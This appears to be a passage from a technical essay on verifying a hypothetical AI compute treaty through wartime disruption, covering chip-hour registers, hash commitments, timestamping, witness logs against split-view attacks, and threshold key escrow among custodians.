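An AI treaty could replace the map with a register of chips and a clock. Every registered chip would have a leaf for every hour, and the state would publish a new root each day, chained to the previous one. In the worked example, one day's tree would have 20,000 × 24 = 480,000 leaves. A chip's number takes 15 binary digits and the hour takes five, so an inclusion proof needs 20 hashes. Over 500 days the state would create 240 million leaves. Their hashes would take about 7.7 gigabytes, while the 500 published roots would take only 16 kilobytes.

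The outer layer of a leaf would give the chip's status (working, idle, switched off or destroyed) and a job number. The inner layer would contain a hash of the job's records, including the roots for its dataset and checkpoints. Inspectors could look at many outer layers and ask for the inner ones only where something seemed wrong.

In an ordinary job log, an idle chip looks the same as a chip running an unlogged job, because neither has an entry. Here the state has to record each idle chip as "idle" and commit to that record. If a sealed power meter shows a rack at full power on the night of day 212 and all 32 of its leaves record idle chips, the state can't later invent a permitted job to explain the power use. To hide the forbidden run, which needs about 6.9 million chip-hours, the state would have to falsify that many leaves day by day, before it knew what other evidence the inspectors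 would find.

The comparison with North Korea does not hold for unregistered chips. Every place in North Korea is on the grid whether or not the government mentions it, so analysts can name any place and get an answer. A chip that the state bought secretly has no leaf, not even an empty one, so opening the entire tree would not reveal it. Inspectors could prove that such a chip was missing from the register, but only after finding it. The register also has to grow during the war, or chips delivered after the inspectors leave will have no leaves either.

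A second tree organised by place would help inspectors ask about a particular site, such as a warehouse with suspiciously large power lines. Each leaf would give the number of AI chips that the state declares at one grid point on one day. For a country the size of North Korea, this would add 75.6 million leaves over 500 days. Philippe and colleagues assume that North Korea would agree not to move weapons between sites and that satellites could watch for movement. Those assumptions are harder to make for AI chips, because computers are easy to move and a few racks are enough for the forbidden run.

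Inspectors can also check a declared missile store by visiting it and counting what is inside, but they can check a past chip-hour only by comparing its leaf with other evidence, such as power readings or re-run samples.

### Near-copies, repeats and deleted data

A dataset tree can't store an empty leaf for every possible text. Philippe and colleagues mention that other data structures avoid storing every empty point. One option is to use a document's hash to determine its position in the tree, through 256 left or right turns, and to store only the branches that contain something. An empty position then proves that the state did not commit to that exact document.

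Changing one comma sends the document to different coordinates, however, so a state could train on a slightly edited version and truthfully show that the original is absent. Liu and Sharma deal with this by also hashing every short run of consecutive tokens. For a window of L tokens, numbered d₁ to d_L, they compute

d₁·aᴸ⁻¹ + d₂·aᴸ⁻² + … + d_L (mod p)

where a is a fixed base and p a large prime. Their sample code uses windows of 32 tokens. A 1,000-token document has 969 such windows, and changing one token in the middle spoils 32 of them, so 937 still match. To avoid every match, a cheat would have to change at least 31 tokens. That is not much of an obstacle, since a language model can paraphrase or translate the whole document cheaply.

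Window hashes have two other weaknesses. Anyone who knows a and p can construct different passages with the same hash, which is why Liu and Sharma also hash each batch with a secure function. The windows contain no random number, so anyone who obtains their hashes can test whether the data contains a given passage. During a war, the state would have to keep these hashes under a commitment too.

Exact repeats can make a dataset look larger than it is. When a level of the tree has an odd number of nodes, Xu and colleagues pair the last one with a copy of itself. A dataset of three documents then has the same root as a dataset of four in which the last document appears twice, so the state could open the commitment as either. The amount of computation in a training run depends on how much data it processes, so inspectors need an unambiguous count. Including position numbers in the leaves, as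 *OVIG* does, solves the problem.

Deletion is harder to reconcile with delayed checking. In the gateway design, Cankaya and colleagues expect the operator to store everything it has hashed for as long as the agreement requires. This can conflict with privacy laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation, which often gives people the right to have their personal data erased. A state can partly satisfy both duties by erasing the document and its random number while keeping the leaf's hash. The rest of the tree can still be verified, and nobody can use the remaining hash to test guesses about what the document said.

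This works only if each document has its own leaf. If the state hashes a whole batch together, it can't open that batch after erasing even one document. Inspectors also can't faithfully repeat a training step once some of its data are gone. And a cheating state could erase incriminating files and claim they were personal data. If it had to record every deletion and its legal basis in the daily chain, it at least couldn't invent the excuse afterwards, and inspectors could compare the wartime deletion rate with the rate before the break.

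### Hash functions over decades

A treaty may need its records long after the inspectors return, and hash functions become less secure as attacks improve. Philippe and colleagues estimate that finding a collision (two inputs with the same hash) by brute force takes about 2ⁿᐟ² attempts for a hash of n bits. For SHA-256 that is 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than anyone can make. Attacks that exploit weaknesses in a hash function's design need fewer. SHA-1, an American standard from 1995, had no known collision until 2017, when researchers produced two different PDF files with the same hash, as cryptographers had expected for years.

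A collision attack discovered after the war does little harm to commitments made during it, because a cheat has to construct both versions of a record before publishing their shared hash. Replacing a record that is already fixed takes a much harder attack, which has to find a different record with the same hash. The greater danger during a break is that the state's own cryptographers have secretly found a way to make collisions. The state could then prepare two versions of a log and decide which one to open after seeing the inspectors' evidence.

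Combining hash functions reduces this risk. Each side could propose a function that it trusts, and the state would use both. Publishing both hashes keeps the commitment binding if either function is secure, but a flaw in either one could expose the record. Philippe and colleagues point to more elaborate combinations that keep each security property as long as one of the functions has it.

The state can also renew old commitments. *MoPS* (2017), a scheme for long-term storage, treats every hash and signature as valid for a limited period and adds a new attestation before the old one expires. If the hash function is weakening, the state has to hash the original records again with a stronger one, because a new hash of only the old hash would still depend on the weak function. At 10 gigabytes per second, reading a year of daily checkpoints (5 petabytes) would take about six days. A state that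 lost the records, or missed the deadline because of the war, could not fix this later.

Renewal extends binding but not hiding, because a rival can copy a published commitment and keep it until somebody finds a way to break it. *ELSA* (2018), another storage scheme, therefore uses commitments that would reveal nothing even to an opponent with unlimited computing power. Binding then depends on limits to the state's own computing power, since a commitment that reveals nothing must be consistent with every possible record, and a state with unlimited computing power could open it as any of them. This is probably the better choice for wartime secrets, because the state can renew the binding on schedule but cannot take back a commitment that its rival has already copied.

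## Proving when a record was made

A state that cheated during the war could fabricate clean records afterwards. In the week before the inspectors return, its engineers could write 500 daily logs in which every chip does permitted work, build the trees, chain the roots together and claim to have done it day by day. Every hash would match. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested a hash-chained ledger for AI work by editing, reordering, deleting or inserting entries in 2,000 trials, and the software flagged every change. But Nakrani concedes that the method fails against someone who controls the storage and recomputes the chain. For the 240 million leaves in the worked example, that would take an ordinary computer only minutes.

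A signature doesn't prove when a record was made, because the signer fills in the date. The state holds its own signing key, so on day 499 it can sign a log dated day 12.

Dating a record requires something outside the state's control. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, describe how to establish the earliest and latest times a record could have been made. A record that contains information nobody could have predicted before a certain moment must have been made after that moment. If outsiders can observe an event that depends on the record, such as the publication of its hash, the record must have existed before that event.

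### Dating one day's log

Suppose the state wants to date its log for day 212.

1. At midnight, a random beacon (a public service that issues a new random number at fixed intervals) releases a number v.
2. During the day, the recording equipment includes v in every leaf that it hashes.
3. At the following midnight, the state computes the root R of the day's 480,000 leaves and extends its chain: h₂₁₂ = H(h₂₁₁ ‖ v ‖ R).
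4. An hour later, a newspaper or public log in a neutral country publishes h₂₁₂.

Nobody could have hashed those leaves before the first midnight, and nobody can change them after the publication 25 hours later.

Other unpredictable values can replace the beacon. *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* mentions the closing prices of several stocks. The value only has to be unpredictable to the state that keeps the log, so a number the enemy chooses would work well.

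The earlier limit on a record's date stops a state from submitting old work as new. A state could save records of permitted training runs before the war, then submit them during the war as current work while its chips trained the forbidden model. The records would pass a re-run because the computations really happened, but they would not contain the wartime beacon values.

Hashing a checkpoint together with a beacon value shows that the hash was computed after the value was published, but the state could have made the checkpoint earlier. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) notes that a stamp sets both an earliest and a latest date for a document only if stamping is part of creating it. For a training run, the state could mix the beacon value into the random seed. Every later checkpoint would then depend on the value, so the run could not have started before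 the value was published.

### Services that certify a date

The simplest way to get a date from an outside party is to ask a timestamp authority. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, a client sends the authority a hash of the record, and the authority adds the time, signs the two together and returns the result. The authority never sees the record itself. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) uses these timestamps to seal records of what AI agents did. A dishonest authority could still sign a false date.

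Haber and Stornetta proposed linked timestamping to prevent a timestamping service from misdating documents. Each certificate contains the client's hash, the time, and information from the previous certificate. The service also tells each client who made the next request. It can't postdate a document, because the certificate would have to include information from requests it hasn't received yet. It can't easily backdate one either, because other clients already hold the neighbouring certificates, and a suspicious inspector can contact those clients one after another. The only fraud Haber and Stornetta could see was a fake chain long enough to exhaust the inspector.

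A state and a timestamping service could conspire on day 480 to backdate a log to day 212. The service would take a genuine certificate from day 211, attach the false one to it as a second successor, and add later customers' requests to the new branch. An inspector who follows the chain forwards from the false certificate would find only real customers, but following it backwards leads to the owner of the day-211 certificate, who remembers a different successor. The state can prepare for this check by stamping meaningless documents throughout the war, so that it is already the genuine successor at many points in the chain. The fraud still fails if a newspaper printed the chain's latest value on day 300, because no links lead from the false log to that value.

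Haber and Stornetta's other scheme needs no central service. The hash of the document selects k people at random from a public list, and all of them sign it with the current time. If half the people on the list would sign a false date, a cheat needs about 2ᵏ attempts to find a hash that selects only accomplices. Haber and Stornetta expected cheats to have trouble finding a plausible document for each attempt, but with a commitment, the state can keep the same document and change only the random number. A modern chip can easily compute the roughly one trillion hashes needed when k = 40, but the number needed when k = 100 is out of reach.

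#### Logs that only grow

A public log can date records for many users at once if its operator never rewrites old entries. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log designed for an untrusted operator. The operator publishes a new root as the log grows and must prove that each root extends the previous one.

A small Merkle tree shows how this consistency proof works. On Monday, the log has two entries and the root b₁. By Wednesday, it has two more entries, which hash to b₂, and the new root is R = H(b₁ ‖ b₂). The operator sends b₂ to an auditor who kept Monday's root. The auditor computes H(b₁ ‖ b₂) and compares the result with R. If the operator had changed either of Monday's entries, the two values would not match.

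Crosby and Wallach report that proving the presence of one entry among 80 million takes 3 kilobytes with their tree, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. A state that publishes 500 daily roots doesn't need this efficiency, but a busy log shared with other users does. Nordberg (2014) reports in *Auditable logs?* that Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses such trees. Sharing such a log would also help a treaty, because thousands of unrelated users' entries would surround each of the state's roots and make it hard to dispute when that root was recorded.

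#### Erased keys and blockchains

An offline recorder can use the single-use signing keys that Liu and Sharma proposed, erasing each one after use so that someone who steals the recorder can't forge earlier entries. But an enemy who captured the recorder on day 300 could still delete the current key and the last ten days of entries, then claim that the recorder broke on day 290. A state that runs its own recorder can keep a copy of the first key and use it to forge entries, so the scheme is useful mainly for sealed devices that the inspecting party supplied.

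A public blockchain, such as Bitcoin's, is a ledger that thousands of computers copy and extend, with each new block requiring a large amount of computation. A state can put its hash into a transaction. To rewrite the block that contains it, a cheat would have to redo that computation faster than the rest of the network. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, although the time written in a block can be wrong by an hour or two. Block hashes are also hard to predict, so they can also serve as a beacon.

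| Method | What inspectors have to trust | How a war could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp authority | The authority's honesty and the security of its key | The host country joins one side and seizes the key |
| Linked timestamps | Other clients who kept their certificates, or surviving publications | Clients disappear or lose their files |
| Randomly chosen signers | A limit on how many would sign a false date | Many signers are unreachable, or live under the state's control |
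| Append-only log | An honest party that sees and compares the roots | Auditors in different countries can't compare what they saw |
| Erased keys | A device that really erased its keys | The owner has 500 days to extract the first key |
| Public blockchain | That no group controls most of the network's computing power | The state loses its connection, or claims that it did |

### Split views

*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) treats both append-only logs and blockchains as places to store short digests. Storing digests would not be enough for a treaty, because a state could prepare ten different histories, publish a digest of each one every night, and after the war reveal whichever best fits the inspectors' evidence. All ten would have genuine dates, because a timestamp proves that a record existed by a certain time, not that it was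 the only one. The treaty would therefore have to name one official chain and allow exactly one numbered entry per day.

A log operator can still cheat by showing different versions of that chain to different people, which is called a split-view attack. The state might send one history to a neutral embassy and another to an international agency. Each history would pass every consistency proof, so neither recipient would notice anything wrong until they compared roots. Beshane built a signed log of AI policy decisions and concedes in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) that its signer could mount such an attack unless users compared their views or relied on an outside witness.

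A witness stores the latest root it has seen from each log. When the operator presents a new one, the witness checks the consistency proof and signs the new root only if it extends the stored one. An honest witness therefore can't sign two conflicting histories. Witnesses do not check whether the entries are true, as transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* points out. Möller, who works on the Sigsum log system, describes a witness signature as evidence that the log has published an item in a way that is hard to "un-publish".

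If the operator signed two conflicting roots, the signatures are proof of cheating that anyone can check. Inspectors can look for such pairs after the war by collecting the roots that each witness stored.

#### How many signatures

If a treaty names n witnesses and requires signatures from k of them, any two groups of k witnesses share at least 2k − n members. A split view succeeds only if every shared witness signs both histories. When two of three witnesses must sign, the overlap can be a single witness, so one dishonest witness is enough for a split view to succeed.

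The witness networks in use today are small and mostly protect software downloads and website certificates. Rudberg (2026), in *Named policies for Sigsum*, explains that Sigsum users choose a policy listing the logs and witnesses they trust and the number of signatures they require. One of Sigsum's test policies requires signatures from two of three witnesses. Its first built-in policy for real use lists two logs and three witnesses, run by three companies with the same parent company. Rudberg acknowledges this as a weakness.

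For a new kind of website certificate, Google's Chrome browser instead requires at least two signatures on the log, one from the organisation that issued the certificate and one from a recognised operator that keeps a copy of the log. Only the operator's signature has to come from outside, since the issuer is the party under scrutiny.

The largest witness deployment that transparency.dev describes consists of 15 small devices called ArmoredWitnesses, which trusted custodians keep in different places. All of them depend on the reputation of one team, TrustFabric, which operates the network. The site also describes a witness for production use that the team is still preparing. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness*, which describes another witness, warns that users are fairly likely to encounter bugs and that nobody gets a phone alert when it fails. These services are at an early stage, and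 a peace settlement would need much more robust ones.

### Dating records during a war

A chain value is 32 bytes, or 64 hexadecimal characters. If the internet fails, an announcer can read it over shortwave radio, or a diplomat can carry it to a neutral capital. The state needs only to send this message once a day and to receive one beacon value. Bayer and colleagues favoured newspaper advertisements because libraries in many places keep copies on microfilm, which makes tampering very difficult.

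The enemy can also record the broadcasts and trust its own copy. It can't forge a value with the state's signature, but it could deny having received one. Neutral witnesses protect the state against that denial.

Bayer and colleagues also describe how two hemispheres could build separate trees and combine the roots later. Two hostile blocs could do the same, with a neutral party joining their trees whenever it has contact with both. Until the trees are joined, each bloc's records would have only that bloc's own dates, so anyone who doesn't trust the bloc would treat the delay as a gap.

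#### Witnesses in the warring states

A network could have two witnesses in each of the two warring states and three in neutral countries. If the treaty requires five signatures out of seven, any two groups of signers share at least three witnesses. The inspected state controls only two, so it can't create a split view without corrupting a neutral witness. If the enemy's two witnesses lose contact, or refuse to sign to make the state look guilty, the other five can still provide the signatures.

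Under that arrangement, if one neutral witness also fails, the state can't publish a valid root until that witness recovers. Lowering the requirement to four would let the state keep publishing, but two conflicting histories could then have only one signer in common, and the state's own two witnesses could sign both.

A witness that loses its data can be worse than one that stops responding. Coproduct's *Split-Trust*, the documentation for a witness program, warns that the program's default version keeps the stored roots only in memory. After a restart, it treats every log as new and could accept an old root as the first one. If a power cut hit a neutral data centre on day 300, the state could present the root from day 211 and start a new branch of the log from there. Witnesses for a treaty would need permanent storage with copies elsewhere.

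#### The longest gap

Interruptions will happen, so inspectors need to know how much damage each one can do. Let p₀ be the last publication before the break, let p₁, p₂ and so on be the publications during it, and let pₙ be the moment when the inspectors return and copy the chain. The value published at pᵢ depends on every entry up to then. From that moment, the state can change only later entries. Just before the next publication, the oldest entry that it can still change is almost pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ old. The state can therefore never rewrite further back than

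G = max(pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ)

which is the longest gap. The state doesn't have to publish the values it missed, because the first value after an interruption covers the entire gap. If contact fails on day 180 and returns on day 201, only those 21 days are open to rewriting.

| Longest gap | What the example site can compute in that time | Share of a forbidden run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 6.9×10²³ FLOP | 7% |
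| 7 days | 4.8×10²⁴ FLOP | 48% |
| 21 days | 1.45×10²⁵ FLOP | 145% |
| 500 days (no publications) | 3.5×10²⁶ FLOP | 3,460% |

With a 21-day gap between publications, the state could finish the forbidden run in 14.5 days and spend the remaining 6.5 writing records that make it look innocent. If a missile hit a power line on day 195, the engineers could log the blackout as starting earlier to hide part of the run. With daily publication, they would already have committed to a record of what the chips were doing on day 194.

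G limits how far back the state can falsify records at any one time, but not the total amount of false history. With weekly gaps, a state could falsify all 500 days, one week at a time. It could also spread the forbidden run over three week-long interruptions, saving a checkpoint at the end of each. Inspectors would have to add up the gaps when they estimate how much computation remains in doubt.

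Roots can be published only as often as someone can get them to the witnesses. Producing them hourly would be easy, since Beshane's prototype built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds on an Apple laptop processor. A state can also deliberately cause a gap in publication and blame the fighting. Witness records would show when publication stopped, but usually not who caused the gap.

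### Renewing old timestamps

Inspectors may examine wartime records decades later, when attackers may be able to forge the signatures on them. If a future computer could recover an old timestamping authority's key, whoever controlled the computer could forge timestamps for any day of the war that would pass verification. Chrome already expects those who sign its new certificate logs to use ML-DSA, a signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. Linked timestamps are less exposed because, as Haber and Stornetta note, the links between them constrain the time even without signatures.

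Old timestamps, like old commitments, can be protected by renewing them before the old method breaks. Putting a stronger timestamp on the old one shows that the old one existed when only the real authority could have issued it. Haber and Stornetta first suggested renewing the certificate alone, but a year later Bayer and colleagues pointed out that if the hash function is weak, the new timestamp must cover the document too.

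### Two sets of books

Timestamps work best against a cheat who decides to lie only after the record has been stamped. Haber and Stornetta call a document "tamper-unpredictable" if nobody had the motive or the knowledge to alter it until long after its creation. They give the example of a company that stamps all its papers every day, so that by the time it learns which ones are incriminating, it can no longer change them without detection.

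A record can be false even if its date is correct. A state that plans a forbidden run knows in advance which records would incriminate it, so it can keep an accurate log for its engineers and a false one for the inspectors. Every night, it puts the day's beacon value into the false log and publishes the root on time. The witnesses sign, the chain grows, and every date is correct. On day 212, all 20,000 chips train the forbidden model while the published leaves record them as answering customers. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges the same limit for records of AI agents, since whoever holds the signing key can seal a false record and no later check of the seal reveals it.

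Prompt publication makes a false log harder to maintain, because the state has to commit to its account each night, before it knows what a defector will reveal or which satellite images the enemy has kept. But a planner who controls the site can usually predict the power meter readings and have the log describe permitted work that would plausibly use that much power. To expose the lie, inspectors have to test whether the described work took place.

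## Who holds the records and the keys during a war

Inspectors can test a wartime log only if the records behind its published hashes have survived and somebody can still open them. Somebody therefore has to look after three different things:

- The public hashes, which are tiny and reveal nothing.
- The full records, meaning the logs, datasets and checkpoints, which are bulky and secret.
- The keys. Anyone with the decryption key can read an encrypted copy of the records. The random numbers in the state's commitments need the same care, though software can derive all 240 million of them in the worked example from one 32-byte seed.

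| Custodian | Public hashes | Full records | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected state alone | It could replace them after the war | Nothing leaks, but the state can delete whatever incriminates it | It can lose them or refuse to hand them over |
| Rival | It can't forge them, but it can deny receiving some | Acceptable only in encrypted form, and only while the cipher holds | It can read any encrypted copy that it obtains |
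| Neutral state or international body | It can settle disputes between the two sides | They survive deletion at home, but spies may reach the custodian | One theft or one change of government can expose everything |
| Mixture | Everyone keeps a copy | A sealed set at home, perhaps with an encrypted set elsewhere | Several holders each keep a part |

The hashes are easy to look after because everyone can have a copy. *The trust machine* (Burford, 2020) proposes a shared ledger for nuclear disarmament in which each participating country runs at least one computer with a full copy. To change an entry secretly, a cheat would have to alter every copy at once. But the ledger accepts new entries only when enough participants agree, so it could stall if fighting cut off too many of them. Plain copies with witness signatures would probably work better during a war.

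### Keeping the records at home

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* rules out sending confidential data outside the monitored facility, "not even in encrypted form", so the full records would stay with the inspected state.

Nobody can break a good modern cipher today, but the encryption has to last longer than the secret stays valuable, because the state can't take back an encrypted file any more than it can a published commitment. If a dataset contains military documents that stay sensitive for 30 years and the cipher fails after 20, the rival has ten years to exploit them. Model weights may lose their commercial value sooner, as better models appear, but an enemy could still study an old military model to learn how to deceive its successors.

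The alternative is a vault on the state's own territory with a seal from each side, so that neither can open it without the other finding out. Iran kept recordings from nuclear inspectors' cameras under a similar arrangement. The state gives up no secrets and can keep working copies of anything it needs during the war. But the state could still burn the vault down, or a missile could destroy it. Guards from the rival could prevent the burning, but they would leave with the rival's inspectors.

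A neutral embassy in the state's capital could hold a second set, since a year of daily checkpoints fits on fewer than 200 disks. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes embassy archives inviolable even in wartime, and it allows a government that closes its embassy to leave the archives with a third country that the host accepts. This legal protection can fail. After militants occupied the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iranians published secret documents they had pieced together from shredded paper. The embassy's copy should therefore be encrypted and the key kept somewhere else.

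### Splitting a key among several holders

Keeping extra copies of a key protects against loss but makes theft easier. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a secret, such as a key, into n shares so that any k of them can rebuild it and fewer than k reveal nothing about it.

Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to rebuild it. The state picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line

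f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11)

where "mod 11" means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The shares are f(1) = 10, f(2) = 2 and f(3) = 5. Two points determine a line, so holders 1 and 2 can work out the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. They then step back from f(1) to f(0) = 10 − 3 = 7.

Holder 1 alone learns nothing about the key, because for each of the 11 possible keys, exactly one line passes through both that key and the point (1, 10), and all 11 lines are equally likely. Unlike the secrecy of ordinary encryption, this doesn't depend on how much computing power the holder has.

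To require four holders, the state uses a cubic with three random coefficients, because four points determine a cubic. Real keys need a much larger prime than 11. A vault that any four of seven people could open would need 35 padlocks, and each person would hold 20 keys.

The state could also split the records themselves among the holders in the same way, so that their secrecy would not depend on a cipher that might later be broken. Each share is as large as the original, so the seven holders would together need about 35 petabytes for a year of daily checkpoints, or roughly €640,000 of disks at the price given earlier. Couriers would have to deliver the shares, because a rival could record an encrypted transmission and break it later. Any four holders could also read everything at once, so a state might accept that risk for its logs but not for its weights.

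#### Shares that holders can check

The inspected state creates the shares, and a guilty state benefits if they don't work. It could hand out seven unrelated numbers, and nobody would notice until after the war. Verifiable secret sharing lets the holders detect invalid shares at once.

*Proactive Secret Sharing*, by Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, uses the cryptographer Paul Feldman's method to let holders check their shares. In the small example, the state publishes 2⁷ = 13 and 2³ = 8, both modulo 23. These values fix the line, though the state publishes neither the key nor the slope itself. Holder 2, whose share is 2, computes 2² = 4 and compares it with 13 × 8² = 832, which is also 4 modulo 23. If the state had sent 6 instead, the holder would have computed 2⁶ = 18 modulo 23 and complained.

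With numbers this small, anyone could recover the 7 by trial and error, but with large primes no ordinary computer can feasibly do so. Herzberg and colleagues warn that the published values still reveal a little about the key, such as its last binary digit. They point to a variant by Torben Pedersen that avoids this.

The check proves that the shares fit together, but not that the resulting key opens the records. *Encapsulated Key Escrow* (Bellare and Goldwasser, 1996) adds a test that the escrowed key matches a particular public key. If the state has to encrypt its records with that public key, the holders know they can decrypt the files, but not whether the files contain real records or random noise. Before hostilities begin, the two sides could open a random sample of low-value records as a drill.

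#### Shares that expire

Over 500 days, an intelligence service might steal one share in March, another in August and two more the following spring. Proactive secret sharing makes the earlier thefts useless by changing the shares regularly while keeping the same key.

In the example, the holders could add the line 5x, which is zero at x = 0. The new line is 7 + 8x (mod 11), and the new shares are 4, 1 and 9. A thief who combines holder 1's old share, 10, with holder 2's new one, 1, gets a slope of 2 and the wrong key, 8. In the full protocol, every holder contributes its own random polynomial, so none of them controls the overall change. If a holder loses its share, the others can restore it without learning what it is.

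The holders have to erase their old shares, because any four who keep theirs can still rebuild the key. Herzberg and colleagues also assume that every message reaches all the holders instantly and that an attacker controls fewer than half of them in any period. They count a disconnected holder as one the attacker controls, so with seven holders, the scheme can tolerate three that are captured or cut off. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, presents a version for networks where messages may arrive late, which is more realistic in a war.

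### Seven holders, any four of whom can rebuild the key

Shamir recommends n = 2k − 1 holders when a key has to survive both accidents and theft. With seven holders and a threshold of k = 4, the key survives the destruction of three shares, and a thief who steals three of the remaining four still learns nothing about the key.

Suppose each holder independently has a 20% chance of losing its share during the war. The key survives if at least four shares do:

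P(survives) = Σ C(7, i) × 0.8ⁱ × 0.2⁷⁻ⁱ, for i = 4 to 7, which is 0.967

Here C(7, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders out of seven. If a rival has an independent 10% chance of compromising each holder, the same sum with 0.1 and 0.9 gives a 0.27% chance of an early leak.

| Holders needed | Key survives | Key leaks early |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 (every holder has a full copy) | 99.999% | 52% |
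| 3 of 7 | 99.5% | 2.6% |
| 4 of 7 | 96.7% | 0.27% |
| 5 of 7 | 85.2% | 0.018% |
| 7 of 7 | 21.0% | 0.00001% |

Requiring every holder's share of a key is risky even in peacetime. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research split the key to its online election among three trustees and needed all three shares to count the votes. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that one trustee, Moti Yung, lost his share and the association had to void the election. Yung was an expert in splitting keys who had co-written *Proactive Secret Sharing* thirty years earlier. According to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025), the association then changed its system to need only two of the three shares. If each trustee had an independent 20% chance of losing a share, that change would raise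 the key's chance of survival from 51% to 90%.

#### When the holders fail together

These percentages assume that holders fail independently, but a war can make several fail for the same reason. Suppose four of the seven belong to one alliance, which has a 10% chance of deciding to pool their shares. Each holder is still only 10% likely to betray the state, but the chance of an early leak rises from 0.27% to 10%. If only three belong to the alliance, they need one more share from the other four, and the chance is about 3.4%.

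Adding distant holders also doesn't help a key survive bombing if one air campaign can reach them all. If the campaign has a 20% chance of destroying all four holders' shares, the key has an 80% chance of surviving, the same as with a single custodian facing the same risk.

In March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles struck two of Amazon's cloud data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, according to Kahn (2026) in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. Cloud companies divide a region into separate "availability zones" so that one accident doesn't stop everything. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the attack knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that standard backup arrangements failed because the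 attacks damaged several sites at once.

The attacks show that two copies in different countries may be exposed to the same campaign, although an outage isn't the same as permanent loss. Kahn also reports an Iranian news agency's claim that Iran chose the Bahrain site to investigate the site's role in supporting enemy military activities. A treaty archive should therefore not share a building with military computing. Key shares are easier to protect because a 32-byte share fits on a sheet of paper, which can be kept in a safe far from any data centre.

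#### Holders who take sides

The treaty might give two shares to the inspected state, two to its rival and three to neutral countries, but each belligerent's holders would act together rather than fail at random. The rival can pool its two shares on the first day and then needs only two of the other five. If it has a 10% chance of getting each one, its chance of getting at least two is 8.1%, about thirty times the original figure. A guilty state can withhold or destroy its own two shares and hope that the war destroys two more. If each of the other five has a 20% chance of being destroyed, the key's chance of survival falls to 74%.

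Seven neutral holders would be better, provided they don't all depend on the same ally, region or supplier. Each belligerent could propose a list and strike names from the other's.

### What war did to real custodians

A neutral custodian can hand what it holds to an invader. In March 1939, days after German troops occupied Prague, the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland received an order to transfer about 23 tonnes of Czechoslovak gold to Germany's central bank. Officials in Prague had signed the order under German pressure, but it was formally valid, so the bank carried it out. A custodian that releases keys on a valid signature could make the same mistake if an invader captures the people who sign.

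Belgium sent about 200 tonnes of gold to France for safekeeping before the German invasion of 1940. After France's defeat, the Vichy government handed the gold to Germany. France later compensated Belgium for the loss, but no custodian of an escrowed key could compensate its owner for a leak.

An apparently neutral party can also be secretly compromised. Many governments bought encryption machines from Crypto AG partly because the company was Swiss. In 2020, journalists revealed that American and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and used rigged machines to read customers' messages. Spreading shares among several neutral countries would not help if they all used equipment from the same compromised supplier.

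A custodian may also stop being acceptable. The Korean armistice of 1953 created a supervisory commission, and each side chose two of its members. North Korea's side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. After communism collapsed in both countries, North Korea forced out the Czech delegation in 1993 and the Polish one in 1995. A treaty therefore needs rules for replacing holders. Proactive sharing can help, since the holders can issue new shares to a changed group without changing the key, but the departing holder must not be able to use its old share.

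### When the holders may release the key

The AI treaty has to define what ends the escrow. A peace treaty is a poor condition, since Korea still had none more than seventy years after its armistice. A decision by the United Nations Security Council would give each permanent member a veto, and some of them are likely to be parties to the AI treaty. A joint declaration by the two belligerents would let a guilty state delay inspection indefinitely.

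A better condition for releasing the key would be an event that the holders can observe, such as inspectors having had access to the declared sites for 30 consecutive days. Each holder would judge independently whether the condition had been met. With a threshold of four out of seven, any four holders can release the key and any four can block its release. Shamir saw such thresholds as a way to let a sufficiently large minority block an action without giving every member a veto.

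The mathematics does not prevent four of the seven holders from opening the records early. The state could reduce this risk by keeping a separate part of the key that is always required. Its secrets would then be safe even if all seven holders colluded, but a guilty state could refuse to supply its part. A state may well insist on this arrangement for checkpoints, but its rival could reasonably demand that it give up its veto over daily logs, whose disclosure would do less damage.

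The treaty can also limit what one release exposes. If the state uses a different key for each of 500 days, each holder needs only 500 shares, or 16 kilobytes, and inspectors who ask about day 212 get only that day's records. Philippe and colleagues similarly match the pace of disclosure to the political process. The holders could also decrypt records jointly without assembling the full key, a technique that Herzberg and colleagues mention, so that no machine would hold a full key that a thief could steal.

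#### Time-lock encryption

A time-lock puzzle delays decryption without relying on anyone's promise. One common design starts with the number 2, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by a large number n, and repeats this t times:

2^(2ᵗ) mod n

Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so 20,000 chips are no faster than one. The person who sets the puzzle can compute the answer quickly because they know the prime factors of n, and they use that answer to hide a decryption key.

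The delay is hard to predict. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* describes a 1999 puzzle that required about 80 trillion squarings. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer, solved it in 2019 after three and a half years of computing, 15 years sooner than MIT's scientists had expected.

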